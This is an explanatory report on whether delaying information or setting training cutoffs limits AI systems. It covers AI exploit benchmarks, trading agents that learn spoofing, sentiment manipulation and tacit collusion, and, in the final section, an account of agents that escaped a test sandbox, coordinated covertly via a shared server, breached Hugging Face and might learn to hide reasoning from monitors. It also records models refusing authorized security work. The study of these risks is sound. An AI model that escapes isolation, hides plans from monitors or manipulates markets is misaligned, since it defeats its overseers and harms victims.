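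*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Security researchers had already shown that all of them were exploitable. The agent had no internet access. For each flaw, it received the published fix instead of a description, and had to crash the kernel version from just before the fix. The study used two OpenAI models, both with a training cutoff of September 30, 2024.

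The last column of the table gives the drop in percentage points from older to newer flaws, with a 95% interval calculated from the counts. A negative number means the model did better on the newer flaws.

| Test | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | −0.6 (−8 to 7) |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 4.1 (0 to 8) |
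| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | −0.2 (−5 to 5) |
| CyberGym | o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | −0.4 (−3 to 2) |
| Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium effort | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 3.0 (−17 to 23) |
| Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra-high effort | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 6.2 (−13 to 26) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, which means only that chance could plausibly explain them. It doesn't mean that the true difference is zero. For GPT-4.1, with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n_1$ older and $n_2$ newer flaws, the usual interval is

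$$p_1 - p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}},$$

which comes to 4.1 ± 4.1 percentage points, or about 0 to 8. (A method better suited to small counts gives −1 to 7.) At one end of that range the cutoff makes no difference, and at the other GPT-4.1 loses most of its already low success rate. The sample of newer flaws is simply too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7%, Wang and colleagues would have needed roughly 1,300 newer flaws rather than 142.

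The other three models in CyberGym did slightly better on newer flaws, which makes a large general effect less likely. But all four models faced mostly the same newer flaws, so their results aren't four independent tests. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had an extreme version of this problem. Its 16 post-cutoff results in each setting came from only three flaws, so the paper warns against a combined before-and-after rate.

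The kernel intervals are wider still. However, Pu and colleagues have other evidence that the successes did not come mainly from memory. Successful runs took between four and five attempts on average, whereas a model that remembered a published solution might need only one. Of the 16 runs that succeeded on the first try, six (38%) involved flaws from after the cutoff, close to those flaws' 42% share of the test.

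### A study that did find a drop

In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tested how well models detect vulnerabilities rather than how well they attack. They gave five models Java files that developers had later changed to fix a flaw, and asked which parts of the code were vulnerable. They scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

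All five models scored lower on flaws cataloged from 2023 onward, by 5 to 26 points. The drop was statistically significant on at least one measure for GPT-4o and o3-mini, but not for the other three. This is a weak test of a training cutoff. There were only 19 newer flaws, and 18 of them dated from 2023. The models' stated cutoffs run from October 2023 to October 2024, so most of the flaws treated as unseen were probably public before training ended. The models may have scored lower because they had seen less text about the newer flaws, or because those flaws were harder.

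Dozono and colleagues found a more consistent drop on code that had never been public. On 35 flaws from one company's commercial product, the share of correct alarms fell from 56% to 34% on average. They acknowledge that this product may be unusually difficult. If the result generalizes, having the code in the training data could matter more than having a report of the flaw there. Vulnerable code is often public long before anyone reports the problem, so a model can be trained on the code but not on the report. A cutoff a year or two back would leave most of that code in the training data.

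### Current scores are much higher

The success rates in *CyberGym* are now out of date. Its best result in 2025 was 22%, from GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a subset of the tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task in which the agent gets only the code. It has to find a flaw, prove it with a crash, and repair the program without breaking anything else. With 90 minutes and $10 per task, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% of 920 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 37.9%. Without the spending cap, Opus 4.6 reached 62.6%, and stronger models have come out since.

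Shi and colleagues also compared results before and after the cutoff, using slightly older models. Claude Opus 4.5 without a spending cap succeeded on 34.2% of tasks with older flaws and 34.8% of tasks with newer ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, which again was not a significant difference.

Memory ought to help more in this test, because the agent gets no description. But the score counts any flaw the agent finds and repairs, and a program often has several. On the main set of tasks, with the spending cap, Opus 4.5 succeeded 19.2% of the time but fixed the recorded flaw only 7.6% of the time. Most of its successes involved other flaws, which remembering the recorded disclosure would not have helped much to find. A before-and-after comparison that counted only the recorded flaws would be more informative.

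Higher scores also reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a drop in ability. If a model solved two-thirds of the older tasks, 142 newer ones would usually be enough to detect a one-fifth drop.

### What these comparisons leave out

In CyberGym and the kernel study, every agent received either a description of the flaw or the fix for it. An agent under an effective recency limit would have neither. The similar scores therefore suggest that memory adds little when the agent can already read a disclosure, but they don't show that an agent can do without one.

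The earlier prediction that agents would do worse on flaws disclosed after their cutoff therefore remains largely untested. A proper test would give an agent a program with a known flaw, without web search or a description of the flaw, and count only attacks that used that flaw.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 security flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the hardest setting, agents got the code and a running copy of the system but no hint about what was wrong. They found flaws worth $9,700 in rewards, and $7,920 of that was for flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. This shows that the agents could find some flaws without having been trained on reports of them. It doesn't show that they were better at finding newer flaws, since 85% of the flaws in the test became public in 2024 or 2025.

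Zhang and colleagues also searched the agents' transcripts for catalog numbers, the standard identifiers of publicly disclosed flaws. Agents named the correct number in 49 detection runs, but only three of those runs succeeded. In all three, the title given to the agent contained the number. Remembering that a program once had a certain flaw seems to help little without the details.

### Fresh information supplied while the agent works

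The effect of details is much easier to see when researchers vary what the same model can read. The next table compares success rates with less and more information. The CyberGym figures cover all 1,507 flaws.

| Test | Model | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | Code only: 3.5% | With description: 9.4% |
| BountyBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No hint: 5.0% | With full report: 67.5% |
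| Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium effort | Fix without explanation: 36% | Fix with explanation: 47% |
| Linux kernel | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra-high effort | Fix without explanation: 39% | Fix with explanation: 56% |
| Kernel exploit generation | Several models | No working example: 7.5% | With working example: 22.8% |

CyberGym has two further levels, which add the location of the fault and then the fix. Wang and colleagues report that both additions greatly improved success. The BountyBench comparison is less exact than the others, because the agent could find any recorded flaw in the first setting but had to exploit a particular one in the second. Still, nearly all these gains are larger than any drop in the first table.

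For known flaws, what an agent can look up matters much more than when its training ended. A developer who sets an early training cutoff but leaves web search on has blocked the less useful source of information. A recency limit has to cover search, security feeds and code downloads to make a real difference here.

Code downloads are probably the hardest to cover. In the kernel study, the explanation is the developer's short message on what a change is for. When Pu and colleagues removed it, the stronger model still succeeded on 39 of the 100 flaws using only the code change. This suggests that $q$, the chance of recovering withheld information in the earlier formula, is about 0.4 for an agent that can read the fix. It may be lower in practice, because Pu and colleagues pointed the agent to the right change, which an agent working alone would have to find among thousands of ordinary ones.

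Once an agent has the fix and its explanation, it can reproduce the flaw quickly. The stronger model's successful runs took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. Making a program crash is well short of breaking into a system, so the comparison doesn't show how long a finished attack would take. But if the technical work takes minutes, any delay in getting the information is a larger share of the total time.

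### Known, unpatched vulnerabilities

The protection a delay gives depends on how soon attacks and fixes follow disclosure. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected public records on 3,758 flaws that attackers had used, as of November 3, 2026. The table shows the intervals they could calculate. Each row includes only flaws for which the two events happened in the order given.

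| Interval | Flaws | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to first evidence of a fix | 365 | 13.3 days | 5 to 42 days |
| Disclosure to first evidence of attack | 2,389 | 298 days | 28 to 1,317 days |
| First evidence of attack to first evidence of a fix | 59 | 7.6 days | 4 to 22 days |

The 298 days in the second row is too long, because most of the attack dates record when a catalog listed the flaw. The attacks began earlier, sometimes by years. In research that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarize, Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and that attackers used, and found an average time to exploit of five days. Attackers had used 97 of these flaws as zero-days, meaning before a fix was available.

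Averages in this field are easily skewed. Householder and colleagues studied 3,164 flaws with public attack code and found that the code appeared after a median of two days but a mean of 91 days, because most of it came out almost immediately and a minority came out very late.

The first row measures when a fix exists, but owners still have to install it, which often takes weeks, as the Qualys data showed. Linux adds another step, because a fix to the main version has to pass through the maintainers of other versions, such as Ubuntu and Android. Anyone can read the fix during this step, which Pu and colleagues say often takes dozens of days and occasionally more than half a year.

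If attacks begin within days and repairs take weeks, a month's delay would keep an AI system from learning about a new flaw while the most machines are exposed. This is the strongest argument for a recency limit in cybersecurity. Bilge and Dumitraş, also cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, studied 18 flaws that attackers had used secretly, and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times after the flaws became public.

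The delay would still leave some machines exposed, because some go unpatched for much longer than the patch-decay formula predicts. It also would not affect attackers whose AI systems have no such limit.

### Undiscovered vulnerabilities

An agent looking for an unreported flaw has no disclosure to read. It needs the program and knowledge of how programs go wrong, and most of that knowledge is old.

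CyberGym includes a small direct test of whether disclosures in a model's training data help it reproduce flaws. Given only the code, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 flaws disclosed after its cutoff, or 3.5%. The rate was the same for the whole set, most of which became public before the cutoff. Five successes are too few for a precise estimate, but the results show no sign that earlier disclosures helped.

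Wang and colleagues' agents went on to find 34 flaws that were unknown at the time. Nine came up by accident, when an agent trying to reproduce one flaw triggered another. These had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 found the other 25 by searching the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found seven and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both models found.

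The scale of discoveries has increased sharply in 2026. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MobileCyBench* that Mozilla credited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 flaws fixed in a single Firefox release. In 2025, Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. Sistany (2026) treats it as settled in *After Cheap Discovery* that a leading model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when told to.

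MobileCyBench tested five agents on 13 Android apps. The agents exploited 19 distinct flaws, at least 18 of which were unknown before the project began. One was in the app for Home Assistant, a home-automation system that can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home. The app accepted reports of the phone's location from any other app on the phone. No one had disclosed this flaw, so a training cutoff could not have withheld a disclosure from the agents.

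Withholding a program's recent source code may do little to stop an agent from attacking it. If flaws commonly survive for two or three years, as those nine did, a year-old copy of the code would contain many that still work today. Access to source code also made only a modest difference in MobileCyBench, where agents succeeded in 28.8% of cases with just the finished app, in a form meant to be hard to read, and 32.8% when they also had the source.

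Topic-based safeguards can affect this kind of attack regardless of the flaw's age. In MobileCyBench, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs, although the researchers had Anthropic's approval for security work. Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0%. Of the 66 runs that included a refusal, 11 still produced a working attack.

When an AI system finds an undiscovered vulnerability and someone reports it, it becomes a known one that owners have to patch. Sistany argues that finding flaws has become easy and that the bottleneck is now fixing them. If so, better discovery will create more known, unpatched flaws, the kind that recency limits can help protect against. It will also give defenders many more warnings to act on.

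### The cost to defenders

Defenders need those warnings promptly, and current agents are much better at repair when they have them. Shi and colleagues gave some agents an input that triggers the flaw and a log of the resulting crash, so the agents only had to repair it. Opus 4.5 then succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% when it had to find a flaw itself. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 87.1% and 65.9%, so the advantage is shrinking as models improve, but it is still large. The gap was even wider in BountyBench, where OpenAI's Codex agent with the o3 model repaired 90% of the flaws when it had the details and found 12.5% without them.

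An organization whose AI tools receive advisories a month late would lose much of this help when it most needs it. Half of the fixes that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date appeared within two weeks of disclosure. A 30-day delay would hide both the flaw and its fix from the organization's tools, while attackers without the limit could read about both. Waiting periods for new software packages similarly delay any fix that a new version contains.

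Outdated knowledge can also make a security agent easier to deceive. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), researchers planted false claims in the reference material that such agents consult, then tested the agents on 11 real flaws. The agents rejected false claims about famous, well-documented flaws but tended to accept those about flaws newer than their training data, because they knew nothing that contradicted them. Claude Opus 4.6 did reject one false claim that an earlier model had accepted, because it knew specific facts about the software involved. An earlier cutoff would increase the number of flaws for which an agent has to trust what it reads.

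Giving defenders separate, faster access to advisories would avoid some of these drawbacks. It works best for commercial software, where the company can tell trusted customers about a flaw before it tells everyone else. With open-source software, the fix is public as soon as the developers add it to the code, and the kernel results suggest that an agent can often work out the flaw from the fix.

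## Markets: delayed data, trading and manipulation

Some market information loses its value in a fraction of a second, much faster than a newly disclosed software flaw, which can stay useful to attackers for weeks. Delaying an AI trading system's data feed might therefore be a safeguard, but whether it would work depends on how the system makes money.

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, defines market manipulation as practices intended to distort a price temporarily, regardless of actual supply, demand or value. The manipulator usually wants to buy or sell on better terms. The forms that matter most for AI need information of very different ages:

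- Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't real. The spoofer has to follow the market closely enough to cancel in time, sometimes within a fraction of a second.
- In a pump-and-dump scheme, the manipulator spreads false or exaggerated claims about something it owns, then sells at the higher price. Making the claims takes little or no market data.
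- Tacit coordination happens when trading programs learn to compete less fiercely without any agreement. They may need only their own past trades and the prices that followed.

Trading on public news before others react is generally legal and isn't manipulation. It is also the most obvious way for an AI system to profit from recent information, and the opportunity can last from minutes to days.

### Races for out-of-date prices

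Suppose a trader is offering a share at £10 when good news makes it worth more. Until the trader cancels the offer, whoever accepts it makes an easy profit, so fast trading firms race to accept it. Ordinary market data shows only the winners, because an order that arrives too late never changes the list of open orders.

In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) identified the losers of trading races by using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in fall 2015, including the exchange's replies to failed orders. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after a loser's, but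 the exchange's computers happened to process it first.

These races made up 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2, but the total came to roughly £1,000 a day for each company's shares. Other investors pay for this indirectly, because traders who post offers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to make up for the races they expect to lose.

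The races cost 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside them, while the average cost of trading was just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, but they extrapolated that figure from one exchange's data, which is now more than a decade old.

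Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that the design of exchanges causes trading firms to compete on speed. As Aquilina and colleagues explain, an exchange processes orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if every firm sees the same public news at the same instant and has the same equipment, one of them must come first and take the profit. Firms therefore keep spending money to become slightly faster.

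Their remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at a single price. Arriving a few microseconds earlier within the interval brings no advantage, so firms have to compete by offering a better price. The auction does this without withholding information from anyone.

Other proposals add a deliberate delay, known as a speed bump. The Investors' Exchange proposed one in 2015, the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016 and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. Delaying every message equally doesn't change the order in which messages arrive, so the same firm still wins. To protect someone who has posted an offer, the exchange has to let that person's cancellations or price updates through faster than orders from traders trying to take advantage of the offer.

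Language models are too slow for these races. A model that answers in one second takes 100,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond winning margin. The competitors are specialized programs, and delaying their data could do harm if they also post offers. In London, firms outside the top six provided 58% of the offers that traders accepted in races. A firm with delayed data would leave even more of its offers out of date, and would probably protect itself by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices or by leaving the market.

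### Programs that learned to manipulate

Most of the evidence on AI manipulation comes from simulated markets. The programs in these markets usually learn by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and coming to favor those that earn the most reward.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) summarizes two such experiments on spoofing. In one, a program with the simple goal of maximizing profit discovered spoofing, provided that it could place and cancel orders. In the other, a program learned to spoof and to disguise it as legitimate trading. Spoofing also works only if the victims have up-to-date information. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman modeled some traders who used the list of open orders to predict prices and others who ignored it. Fake orders can directly mislead only the first group.

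A trader can also manipulate a price through real purchases and sales. Suppose that buying one share always raises the price by $1, but selling nine at once lowers it by only $3. If the price starts at $100, a trader who buys nine shares one at a time pays $101 for the first and $109 for the last, or $945 in total. The trader then sells all nine together at $106 each and receives $954, for a profit of $9.

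This example is artificial, and fees could easily wipe out the profit. But it shows how a manipulator can profit without any news, as long as it knows how the price responds to its own orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a learning program rediscovered manipulative strategies in a simulated market without being given a model of the market in advance. In the simulation, trades had lasting effects on the price that were not proportional to their size.

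Manipulation can pay even when the trades themselves lose money. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a trader with outside investments tied to a benchmark, a published reference value calculated from market trades. They tested simple trading rules and strategies that a program had learned. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly from its outside investments, at the expense of anyone holding the opposite position. Such a manipulator mainly needs to know its own holdings and how the benchmark is calculated, neither of which comes from a live price feed.

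### A program that controlled its own publicity

Byrd's experiment added a language model. He replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities over five days and let a learning program trade alongside them about every 30 seconds. The program could see its own holdings and open orders, and snapshots of the order book (the list of all traders' open orders) taken every five seconds. It also chose how positive or negative to sound about the stock, and a small Llama model turned that choice into a social media post. A second trader read a sample of the posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone.

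The program's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what its actions meant. When its posts reached the other trader, the program's average profit over a one-hour session rose by roughly 50%, from about $533 to $803 per security. Byrd concludes that the program had learned to use its posts to influence prices.

Chance could plausibly explain the result. Results varied by thousands of dollars between sessions, and each version of the experiment had 180 trials. A rough 95% interval from the published averages and standard deviations runs from a loss of about $120 to a gain of about $660. The true uncertainty may be smaller, since both versions replayed the same days. Byrd also measured profit on the same hour the program had trained on, which tends to make a trading strategy look more profitable than it is.

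Making a false claim requires little current knowledge. One post promoted Apple's most anticipated iPhone yet and its A16 chip, which Apple had introduced in 2022, well before the trading days in the experiment. The mistake made no difference to the other trader, whose software judged only whether the post sounded positive. Human investors might have noticed it, but a rumor about a company can be persuasive without recent facts.

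### Coordination without an agreement

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs could learn, without communicating, to earn more than they would under normal competition. The simulated programs had access to an asset's true value, which other traders did not. Each program's record of the past contained only the asset's value and price in the previous period.

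A program in this position can profit by buying when the asset is underpriced, but buying aggressively pushes up the price and reveals the program's information. If all the programs trade less aggressively, they can share a larger profit, but each could earn more by trading aggressively while the others hold back.

The programs solved this problem in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading and prices did not adjust too efficiently, they learned to treat an unusually large price movement as a sign that someone had traded too aggressively. They responded by trading aggressively themselves, which reduced everyone's profits. The threat of this response kept them trading cautiously the rest of the time.

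In markets with more random trading, or where prices adjusted efficiently, the programs coordinated because of a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity." An aggressive strategy has more variable results, so it will sometimes lose money through bad luck. After a bad loss, a program might drop the strategy even though it was profitable on average, and never correct the mistake. A lucky gain doesn't have the opposite effect, because the program keeps using the strategy until the results average out. Over time, all the programs came to trade too cautiously, and because they all did, their profits rose.

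Both kinds of coordination made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. The experiment is a proof of concept that used simple programs, all with the same learning method and settings. Dou and colleagues say this similarity helped the programs coordinate but was not essential, and that real trading firms may also end up using similar AI models.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the result collusion because the word implies a secret agreement and wrongdoing, while the study says there was neither agreement nor intent. The objection matters for deciding whether a firm has broken the law, but it doesn't affect the finding that other traders get a worse deal.

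### How quickly news loses its value

Language models can trade on news without manipulating the market. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's share price. For example, when a rival abandoned a takeover of the insurer Humana, GPT-4 judged the news bad for Humana, whose shareholders would lose the chance of a premium. A commercial scoring system had rated the same headline positive.

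The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021, so it could not have learned the results in training. The table shows how well its judgments predicted returns on news released during trading hours. Each figure is the average difference in return between a neutral and a positive headline, or between a negative and a neutral one.

| Period | Difference in return |
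|---|---|
| Previous day's close to 15 minutes after release | 1.75% |
| 1 to 15 minutes after release | Not distinguishable from zero |
| 15 minutes after release to the close | 0.19% |
| That day's close to the next day's close | 0.12% |

By far the largest movement was over almost immediately, and some of it may have happened before the news came out. A trader who read the headline after publication could profit only from the smaller, slower movement that followed. A 15-minute delay would have removed little of that opportunity. Waiting until the close would have left about 38% of it, and most of it would have been gone by the end of the next day. In the earlier formula, this signal's half-life is less than one trading day.

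The delay would have to apply to the news rather than to the model's price feed, because GPT-4 sees only the headline in the main version of the strategy. In that version, the trader buys or sells at the market's opening and closes the position at the end of the day.

How quickly prices adjusted also depended on the type of news. Prices reacted to earnings reports and clinical trial results almost at once, but kept moving after reports of insiders trading their own company's shares. This later movement was stronger for small companies. A delay that removes the profit from trading on one company's earnings may therefore leave plenty of time to trade on less prominent news about another.

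For overnight news, the strategy returned 0.34% a day before trading costs, but a cost of 0.20% for each purchase and later sale made it unprofitable. Its performance also declined, with its Sharpe ratio (return relative to how much that return varies) falling from 6.54 at the end of 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024.

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that wider use of language models made prices react faster. The information would then lose its value sooner, so even a brief delay would cost a trader more. But GPT-4's knowledge also became more outdated over the period, which could partly explain the decline. Testing a newer model on the same 2024 headlines could help separate the two explanations, as long as its training ended before 2024.

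### Why tests on past prices mislead

Memorization makes many trading studies unreliable, as it does forecasting tests on past events. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could state the exact level of the S&P 500 stock index on certain past dates and often recall unemployment and growth figures.

The researchers then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters up to its actual training cutoff. Its accuracy fell to 40% for quarters after that cutoff. The 40% figure is very imprecise because it covers at most eight quarters, but the near-perfect scores before the cutoff clearly came from memory.

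Hiding names and dates didn't reliably stop GPT-4o from recognizing a text. Researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from a transcript of a furniture company's call with investors, and GPT-4o still correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. In a larger test, it recognized every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call.

Poor results on past data are also hard to interpret. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that seems to forecast badly might lack the skill, or might be following instructions to pretend it doesn't know the outcome. Live trials avoid this problem, as do models with early training cutoffs, such as the DatedGPT series of Yan and colleagues.

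### Live trials in 2025 and 2026

Chen and Pu (2026) report one of the larger live trials in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. From April 2025 to January 2026, they asked a leading American AI model to rate each company in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. After the market closed each day, the model searched the web for itself, including social media. They calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the 20 highest-rated shares at the next opening and holding them for a day.

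These shares gained about 50% over the nine months, compared with about 26% for the index. After allowing for common sources of risk, the advantage was 0.18% a day, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.33%. Estimated trading costs were less than a tenth of this advantage. The returns were calculated rather than earned in real trades, and nine months is a short time to judge an investment strategy.

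The model could not identify shares that would do badly. Chen and Pu suspect this is because companies and enthusiastic investors surround bad news with misleading optimism. In contrast, Lopez-Lira and Tang found that GPT-4's judgments predicted later returns best when the news was bad. The difference may be because GPT-4 received relevant headlines directly, while the newer model had to find and judge its own sources.

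The timing matters more here than the size of the profit. Some of the information was many hours old when the market opened but still seemed to help. A 15-minute delay would have made little difference to a system that had all night to search. Chen and Pu did not test older information, so their results can't show whether a delay of two days or a week would have removed the advantage.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a continuing contest in which AI agents trade daily on live data. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), another live test, found that high scores on ordinary AI tests did not translate into good trading. *StockBench* (2025) gives agents daily prices, company accounts and headlines, and is designed to avoid prices they might remember. Any of these tests could measure the value of recency directly by running two copies of the same agent, one with current information and one with delayed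 information.

### What a delayed feed would prevent

A delay of even one second would keep a program from competing in the fastest trading. It would also make spoofing riskier, and would probably hinder it more than any other form of manipulation. A spoofer wants to cancel its fake order before anyone accepts it, but with old data it may not notice the market price approaching the order. It could cancel every order after a few milliseconds without looking at the market, but it would have less control over the risk.

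A delay of about two trading days would remove most of the gain that Lopez-Lira and Tang measured from trading on news, but a delay of minutes would remove little of it. The delay would have to cover headlines, web search and social media as well as prices. As in the forecasting tests, a live price feed would probably restore some of what the delay removed.

A delayed feed could make it harder for an AI system to choose when to sell after inventing a rumor, but it would not stop the system from inventing one. The effect on timing would depend on the length of the scheme. In Byrd's simulation, a 15-minute delay would have put the program about 30 decisions behind the market, but the same delay would hardly matter in a scheme that lasts a week. Restricting the system's ability to post publicly would address the false claims more directly.

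The effect of a delay on tacit coordination is harder to predict, because Dou and colleagues did not vary the age of the data. A long delay would probably weaken coordination that depends on detecting and punishing aggressive trading, since a program that traded aggressively could profit for longer before the others responded. Coordination that results from overcautious learning doesn't require the programs to monitor each other, so a delay might not affect it.

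Any system that can trade can also get around a delayed price feed by buying a single share and seeing what it paid. A broker has to confirm completed trades, so hiding the price would mean withholding the system's own results from it. In the earlier formula, $q$, the chance of obtaining withheld information another way, is close to 1 for the current price of any share the system can buy. A delay is more effective for a system that only gives advice, or one whose orders wait for a person or a scheduled auction.

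### Who could impose the delay

No single exchange could keep current prices from AI systems. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues trading the same American shares. If one exchange delayed its data, traders could still follow the price on the others. An exchange also can't easily tell whether a customer's data ends up with a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Delaying the data for everyone would hurt the investors and market makers who rely on it.

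The firm that runs the AI system is in a better position to impose a delay, because it controls the system's feeds, search tools and access to a broker. But it has little commercial reason to delay its own data while competitors trade on current data. A broker could impose a delay on accounts it knows are run by AI agents, but customers could move to another broker. A rule covering all regulated firms would avoid that problem within one country, though traders elsewhere might still have live data.

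Existing laws prohibit manipulative conduct itself, however old the trader's information is. Byrd notes that pump-and-dump schemes have counted as securities fraud in the United States since at least 1934, and that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing. These laws are harder to apply when a program discovers a manipulative strategy by itself, because the definition of spoofing depends on an intent to cancel the order.

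According to Dou and colleagues, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, has also warned that trading programs could coordinate without any agreement. Its former chair, Gary Gensler, said that high-frequency trading programs were already cooperating without human input. Regulators in several countries had investigated trading speed, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus in 2021 about which rules, if any, were appropriate.

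If regulators did require a delay, they would need to exempt the systems that detect manipulation. To stop a spoofer before other traders lose money, an exchange has to see fake orders as they appear. Unlike an open-source project that publishes a security fix, an exchange can give its own investigators immediate access to the data without giving it to everyone else.

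## Leaving recent text about AI out of training

Market price data is useful for only seconds or days, but an account of how AI agents escaped their developer's control could stay useful to later models for years. A rolling delay would only postpone when models learn from such an account, so the main proposal for withholding it uses a fixed training cutoff.

### The proposal for an April 2026 cutoff

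In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks inside isolated computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents with separate tasks had used a shared software server as a message board to trade discoveries and divide up work. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs of trouble.

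*We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. It argues that no developer should train a model on later material, because accounts of the incident could teach future models three things:

- How to avoid detection. The accounts describe what the agents did, how people reacted and why. A model with harmful aims could use this to avoid being caught.
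- How to coordinate. By the author's estimate, only about half of the agents discovered the message board. Later models would know from the start that such coordination is possible, and which channels had worked.
- Why to hide their reasoning. Many passages of the agents' private reasoning are now public. A model that trained on them could learn that people read its reasoning, and that it should leave harmful plans out.

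The last risk would weaken a safeguard that OpenAI now depends on. The company says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The public learned of the breach in July, but the author chose a cutoff in April because the earliest published example of this undetected coordination dates from May. Traces of it may have reached the web before anyone recognized them. If a company reported an earlier example, the author would move the cutoff earlier.

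Some leading models already meet this limit or come close, since the stated cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both fall before the July disclosure. Unless later training phases included news of the disclosure, the proposal would mainly affect future models.

### Did the agents need to read about it?

One commenter on the post doubted that excluding the reports would help much, arguing that the core problem was reinforcement learning. OpenAI's account largely supports this. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then rewarded it. OpenAI also believes the secret communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together.

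The agents behind the incident could not have read about it beforehand, so withholding the reports would not remove the original cause. A cutoff on text also doesn't cover what a model learns by trial and error in its developer's training runs. The author replied that developers should stop any reinforcement learning that proves dangerous, but thought they were very unlikely to do so. If they don't stop, they could at least avoid giving the models specific examples of misconduct.

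Another objection is that models can work much of this out for themselves. A commenter cited a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on how the communication began. The first agent to send a message had found a directory that another agent had made, and realized that other agents could read what it wrote there. If Anyone Builds It's *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers* argues more broadly that an AI smart enough to be dangerous can figure out that resources are useful without reading it anywhere.

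This argument is convincing for general ideas but less so for details. A model could not work out by reasoning alone which channels a company failed to monitor in 2026. Even an idea that some agents can discover becomes more dangerous if every agent starts out knowing it.

The incident shows that reading can change what agents do. Once online, some of them found the research paper about the test they were taking. It led them to believe they needed more than the correct answer to pass, and as a result many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such requirement. But the agents read the paper while they were working, so a training cutoff would not have kept them from reading it.

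### Training models with and without text about AI
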